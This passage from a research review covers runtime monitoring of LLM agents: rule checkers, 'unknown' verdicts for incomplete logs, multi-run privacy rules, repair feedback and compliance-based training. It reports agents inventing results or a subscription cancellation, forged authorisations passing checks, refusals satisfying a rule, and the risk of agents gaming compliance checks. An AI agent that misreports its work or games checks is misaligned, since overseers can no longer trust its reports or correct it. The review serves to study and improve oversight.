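An independent log also matters because, as Bühler and colleagues point out, a trace that the agent reports about itself is good evidence only if the agent cooperates. If the agent's own message is the only sign that the tests passed, a run with passing tests and a run with an invented result can leave the same record. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that the agent was supposed to obey (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*). A checker should therefore take approvals and results from the systems that issue them.

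### Answering "unknown"

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) explains that a checker that treats an incomplete log as complete can report false violations and miss real ones. For example, it reports a false violation if a refund's eligibility check is missing from the log, and misses a real one if the missing entry is a refund issued without a check. The remedy is to add a third verdict, "unknown", for when the log is too incomplete to tell whether a rule was broken.

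Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that such a verdict is necessary when a rule depends on reports from several sources, some reports may never arrive, and the checker has to answer by a deadline. Their proof uses two runs that look identical to the checker at the deadline, only one of which contains a violation. When the evidence is incomplete, their system changes "no violation" to "unknown" but leaves "violation" unchanged. Keeping the "violation" verdict works when the recorded events prove it, as with two refunds on the same order, which break the desk's rules whatever else is missing. It doesn't work for a refund with no recorded eligibility check, because the check may have happened without appearing in the log. For violations of this kind, Yu and colleagues require evidence that the log covers the whole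 period in which the required action could have happened.

Numbering the entries helps a checker detect missing log entries. If the log contains entries 5 and 7 but not 6, entry 6 is missing. A lost final entry leaves no gap, so each source also has to report its highest number regularly. Numbering can't reveal an argument that the log was never meant to store, or an action taken outside the logged tools.

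One missing fact does not always make the whole verdict unknown. Yu and colleagues use Kleene's three-valued logic, which orders the values as false < unknown < true and gives "A and B" the lower of A's and B's values. Suppose a refund requires both a verified customer and a passing check, and the check result is missing. The requirement is false if the verification failed and unknown if it succeeded.

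The same approach works with numbers. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) shows how to calculate with missing and imprecise values and still reach a verdict when the remaining information is sufficient. At the refund desk, restocking fees never exceed 15%, so the authorised refund on an eligible EUR 200 order is between EUR 170 and EUR 200. Even without the eligibility result, a refund of EUR 120 is certainly wrong, but the verdict on a refund of EUR 180 is unknown because it might be right.

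These verdicts differ from those of Xiao and colleagues, whose four verdicts, such as "currently violated", express uncertainty about the rest of the run. That uncertainty disappears when the run ends, but missing evidence may still be unavailable. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues also use four verdicts, but their "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" mark conclusions from an unreliable component. They note that a system facing both kinds of uncertainty would have to record them separately.

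A checker that can answer "unknown" may not do so properly. In CAVERT, a system built by Yu and colleagues, language models extract facts from a log and fixed rules give the verdict. When the researchers removed evidence, CAVERT still reported "no violation" in 25 of 76 cases that should have been undetermined. A checker that always answered "unknown" would be useless, even though it would never be wrong.

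### Faults that are on the record but hard to read

A false promise in a reply is a different problem, because the record contains the evidence. The invented cancellation in Mohammadi's test reads "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The correct run lacks that sentence, so the two records differ. More logging wouldn't help. The rule needs a way to turn the sentence into a fact it can compare with the tool calls.

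The simplest way is to search for particular words. In the simulation by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, an aircraft with a protective medical marking is allowed to carry only medical supplies. The cargo field in its manifest contains only the word "cargo", and the ammunition is mentioned only in the free text. A program searches for words from a fixed list and reports a match as "presumably violated", never as a definite violation. At the refund desk, a list containing "cancelled" would catch the sentence above but miss "your subscription won't renew".

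A company could instead require the agent to list its promises in fixed fields, although the agent might leave one out. A language model could extract the promises, as in FORMALJUDGE, but the verdict would then depend on that model. If none of these methods is used, the checker should report the reply as unchecked.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some requirements can't be checked from one trace even if it is complete. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when a user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and in another, it is a confidential job interview. The same times are free in both, and the assistant offers a free slot each time. If the reason for the busy slot changes which free slot it offers, it reveals something about the reason. The rule is

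for all runs t and t′: if request(t) = request(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′).

Such a rule is called a hyperproperty. A single run can't violate it, because a violation requires two runs with different offers. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a checker that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A checker could block every offer made after the assistant has read the reason, but it would also block harmless ones. In their experiment, nine language models approved nearly all the actions when shown them separately, but objected when shown both runs together.

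*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains that standard temporal logic can't express rules that relate several traces. HyperLTL, a logic from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), adds the quantifiers "for all traces" and "for some trace". A monitor for such a rule may have to store earlier traces and compare each new one with them. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce this work by skipping redundant comparisons and keeping only one copy of the opening steps that traces share.

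A suitable second run may never occur in ordinary use, because two users' calendars rarely differ only in the reason for one meeting. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) lets a monitor construct traces for comparison. A tester could also change the reason and run the assistant again. But an assistant that chooses partly at random might offer different slots by chance, so the tester would need to run each version many times and compare how often it offers each slot. Even a clear difference would not identify a faulty step, because each run follows the procedure on its own.

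## Does knowing the location help repair the agent?

One way to test a diagnosis is to act on it. If a checker has identified the right step or layer, an agent told this should do better on its next attempt than one told only that it failed. Being told the location seems to help in some cases, but much of the measured benefit comes from other information provided with it, such as the cause of the fault or a list of valid alternatives. Researchers don't seem to have cleanly separated these effects for an agent that follows a written procedure.

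### What would a fair test compare?

In the refund run with four possible faults, the agent checked eligibility on order B instead of order A at step 3. To find out what a diagnosis of this run is worth, a researcher could restart the agent many times on a fresh copy of the desk, with one of five messages:

| Message to the agent | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The run failed. | the value of a second attempt |
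| The run failed at step 1. (false) | the effect of any specific hint |
| The run failed at step 3. | the value of the location |
| At step 3, you checked the wrong order. | the value of the cause |
| At step 3, check order A. | the value of the remedy |

The location is useful if the third message leads to more successes than the first two. The last message reveals the answer, so a success after it is weak evidence for the diagnosis. The researcher should also try the repaired agent on new requests, because a fix may work for only one order or break something else.

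*LEAF* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, comes close to this design. It started fresh agents from the same failed first attempts, between 14 and 18 per model, and allowed each agent one retry. Some agents were told only that the attempt had failed. Others were also told the size of the error, its physical cause, or a repair that had worked in simulation. *LEAF* concludes that diagnosing the cause is the main bottleneck for the strongest models. A fully specified repair could do harm, because agents followed it rigidly instead of adjusting to what the robot saw and touched. However, *LEAF* did not test a message that gave only the location of the fault.

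Another robotics study, *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), shows that a location is likely to matter when the final result doesn't reveal the error. In a tool-hanging task, an agent with feedback on whole attempts kept blaming and revising the final reaching movement, and it succeeded in 7% of new trials. When it also received the results of each stage, it found an earlier error and succeeded in 90%. In a syringe-packing task, the final position showed what had gone wrong, and feedback on whole attempts was enough to reach 90%.

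### A location without a remedy

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested feedback from a rule-based program, with no judge model. A language model had to win 50 small text adventure games by writing plans of up to four commands, with four attempts per game. The program rejected any plan that contained an impossible command. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open.

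The table separates games won on the first attempt, before any feedback, from games won later. The later wins are calculated from the published totals.

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: first attempt | Later | Llama-3.1-8B: first attempt | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Location and rejected command | 11 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 9 | 26 | 6 | 23 |
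| The same plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 9 | 27 | 7 | 22 |

This experiment also didn't test a bare "failed" message, because the original error message already gave the number of the faulty command. It does show that knowing the location is often not enough. With the original message alone, Qwen later won only 6 of the 42 games it had not won on its first attempt. When the message also listed valid commands, it won 26 or 27 of 41. The list held up to 12 commands and sometimes included the winning one, as it did for the spork.

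Rules differ in how much of the fix they specify. If an agent issues a refund without a passing eligibility check, the broken rule identifies the missing call. If the agent invents an item code, the grounding rule shows that the code is wrong but not which code is right.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) studied agents that revise themselves after a failure. In one experiment, small models saw a failed question with its correct answer and then rewrote their own instructions. Qwen3-4B repaired a given failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. The difference was only 7 points for Phi-4-mini and could be due to chance. An agent that wrote programs with a library of helper functions showed no difference.

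He also varied which parts the agent could change. Some of the helper functions contained planted bugs, and the agent could rewrite either the whole library or only the function known to affect the failed task. Confining the change to that function improved accuracy on new tasks by 6.8 points more than rewriting the whole library. For written instructions, confining the change to the relevant section made no clear difference for Qwen and was 2.5 points worse for Phi. Knowing the location may therefore help more when the fault is in one piece of code than in a page of instructions.

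A model can identify the right location and still explain the fault incorrectly. One planted rule told the agent to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the expected answer was "5". An AI assistant classified the models' 12 diagnoses and found that seven mentioned this rule. In six of those seven, the model claimed that the agent had not followed the rule, when following it was the problem. None of the 12 revisions fixed the fault, and two stated the rule more firmly.

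### Correcting the agent during the run

A checker that runs alongside the agent can respond as soon as a call breaks a rule. Elkoussy and Perez tried this with the tasks and seven models described earlier, using only rules whose violation can be confirmed before the run ends. In the "warning" setting, the checker blocks the call and warns the model. If the model's next call is identical, the checker treats it as deliberate and lets it through. In the "termination" setting, the checker also blocks the call, but it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

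| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Warning | Termination | Correct answers: no intervention | Warning | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
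| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but raised the share of correct answers for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct answers fell by 23 points. Without warnings, this model usually reached the right answer in an order that the checker rejected, so the warnings may have disrupted work that was harmlessly out of order.

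Elkoussy and Perez write that termination was the worst setting for four models, but their compliance figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Measured by correct answers, termination was the worst setting for five.

They compare the two settings to judge which mistakes a model can correct once told. A model that improves with warnings but not with termination can follow the rule, but needs more reminders than the termination setting allows. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest case, with compliance of 0.867 under warnings and 0.530 under termination. If a model scores about the same in both, either warnings don't help it or it rarely breaks the same rule three times.

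Compliance alone can exaggerate this gap. A blocked call never runs, so blocking can remove a violation from the trace even if the model's next decision is no better. Ending a run early omits later calls, and missing calls also fail the order rules. Correct answers are therefore better evidence, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash they show the same pattern.

A model can also heed a warning without correcting the mistake. Models repeated a blocked call in at most 4.1% of cases in any layer. But Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 interventions over global order and prompt-derived arguments in 360 runs, or roughly 270 per run, though one call may trigger several. It kept dropping blocked calls and proposing others that also broke rules.

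*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more help. It takes a "skill", a written procedure for one type of task, and turns its steps and their dependencies into a state machine. Before each action, a program checks whether the steps that the action depends on are complete. If they aren't, the program blocks the action and sends the agent a hint. It also gives advice when the agent enters a step, warns once about actions that led to past failures, and prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing.

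In one run, an agent had to compare quarterly and annual economic data. It tried to adjust the figures for inflation before converting them to the same frequency. The program blocked the action and named the missing step, and the agent went back to do it.

Lu and colleagues tested 15 skills on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with two models each. They kept only skills that all four combinations of agent and model could already carry out at least some of the time. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and token use rose by 8.7%. No version of the experiment told the agent only that it had "failed", but versions with parts removed give some idea of where the gain came from. The averages below are calculated from the results for the four combinations.

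| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Agent with the skill only | 62.6% |
| Without advice on entering a step | 65.3% |
| Without warnings about past failures | 68.4% |
| All guidance in the prompt at the start | 73.5% |
| Full system | 77.7% |

Without the advice, the dependency checks and failure warnings together added 2.7 points. Putting all the guidance in the prompt, before the agent had made any mistake, added 10.9 points. Delivering guidance at the relevant step added another 4.2. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the guidance, and a smaller part from giving it at the relevant step.

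These runs use no judge model. GPT-5.4 writes the guidance beforehand from the skill and past traces, and as part of this it identifies the step that may have caused each past failure. In the experiment, ordinary programs checked which runs had succeeded. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model for this check where no such program exists.

### Revising the procedure after the run

A fault may also lie in the procedure itself, in which case correcting one run doesn't prevent the same fault in the next. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a workflow by what must be true before it and what should be true after it. It writes these conditions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before a run, Lean checks whether earlier steps supply everything that later ones need, assuming each step does its job. After a run, the system checks the conditions against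 the trace and reports which step broke a condition. A language model then uses this report to revise the workflow, and the agent tries the same problem again.

The most relevant test used 20 questions about AI papers that agents had first answered wrongly. In one version, the revising model received a report of the faulty step and the broken conditions. In the other, it rewrote the workflow from the trace without that report. Across five models, the guided version solved about 22% of the failed cases and the unguided version about 15%. The published percentages fit about 60 attempts per model, so the 7-point difference is about four attempts per model. This is close to a fair test of the diagnosis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because the report also included the broken conditions.

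On 50 difficult coding tasks, revision raised the share solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. That comparison is weaker because the agents had another attempt and the revising model could use test results. Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks a second attempt with the unchanged workflow would have solved.

In one coding task, the agent fixed a symptom and missed the underlying bug. The system placed the fault at the later verification step, which had accepted the fix even though tests were still failing. The revised instructions required the agent to trace the whole chain of errors, and the next attempt succeeded. The best step to repair is therefore not always the one where the first mistake occurred.

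Checking the workflow before a run also led to a successful repair. Several steps in one workflow started without the earlier conversation that their instructions referred to. Restoring the conversation raised GPT-5.2's score on the coding tasks from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

*Lean4Agent* still uses a judge model for some conditions. Language models write the conditions, and a manual review found errors in 36 of 1,460. Lean or another program can check 1,302 of them, but the other 158 need a judge model, for example to decide whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is complete. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement depends on those 158.

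### Training on the rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. It attempted each of 300 short tasks 16 times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward was

R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e^(−d),

where C is the compliance score and d is the edit distance from the reference run. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format. A run with C = 0.8, a correct answer and d = 1.5 earns 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.71. With a wrong number in the right format, it earns 0.48.

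| Tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Short tasks with unseen patterns | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Short tasks with unseen tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

The gains on unseen patterns and tool names suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of calls. It also averaged 9.1 calls per benchmark task, down from 50.5. But its success rate on the template that combines nested loops with branching stayed at 0%. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the compliance score cannot guide training if the model never produces even a partly correct run.

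These gains can't be credited to the compliance score (C) alone, because the reward also included the answer (A) and the distance from a correct run. Training with A alone would be like telling the agent only whether it failed. Elkoussy and Perez do not report results for training with A alone or C alone.

### Passing the checks without doing the work

An agent trained on checks may learn to satisfy them without doing the work. The refusals that passed the rule about supported answers show how this could happen, although they came from a change of prompt rather than training. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a model trained only on compliance could produce almost empty runs. They consider this ruled out in their experiment because compliance, correctness and closeness to the reference run all improved together. That is good evidence against widespread gaming with the combined reward, but it doesn't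 show what would happen with training on the rules alone.

One template, a simple task with nested loops, makes the overall result less clear. The untrained model had a compliance score of 0.956 on it and answered six of seven cases correctly. After training, it answered one correctly. Elkoussy and Perez say the original runs were too short to have executed the loops. That is hard to reconcile with the high score, because a missing call should have broken the rules on counts and order.

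### When the check reveals the answer

A test of a diagnosis is worthless if the check has already identified the fault. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, found this problem in their own work. Their agent was a program, rather than a language model, that made decisions as demand and stock levels changed. They planted faults in its components and turned the resulting discrepancies into "conflicts", sets of components in which at least one must be faulty. A solver then chose the group with the lowest total weight that included a member of every conflict.

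Zhu and Chang expected an exact solver to beat a simpler one, but the two chose identical components in all 12 development cases and found the planted fault in the same nine. An audit of nine cases traced this to some checks that each tested a single component and a probe that altered the same component. Together they produced conflicts containing only the planted fault. After Zhu and Chang removed the most direct of these checks, the system still recovered the fault in eight of the nine cases because the probe still revealed it. In every case, the solvers had nothing left to decide once the program had applied the forced choices.

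Feedback used for repairs can leak the answer in the same way. One of He's agents copied "Answer: 11" from the failed question into its new instructions, which would fix its answer to that question but help with almost nothing else. Leaving out that agent reduced the measured advantage only from 24.5 to 23.1 points, so the leak did not explain the result. A rule checker at the refund desk would cause a similar problem if it reported "the refund should be EUR 180", because the agent could then pay the right amount without learning to check eligibility.

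### Stopping halfway

Blocking a call before it runs prevents that call's effects, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. If an agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, and the checker ends the run because the booking breaks a rule, the customer is left without a flight. Elkoussy and Perez warn about such half-finished transactions, but their experiment doesn't show how often they occur, because its tools only do arithmetic and nothing needs to be reversed.

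The right response depends on what the agent has already done. At the refund desk, ending a run after the order lookup is harmless, but ending it after the payment leaves a customer without a reply. Elkoussy and Perez mention two alternatives, undoing the earlier steps or passing the case to a person, but they have not tested either. *SkillSentry* reduces the risk by letting the agent continue if the checker crashes, although violations then go unchecked.
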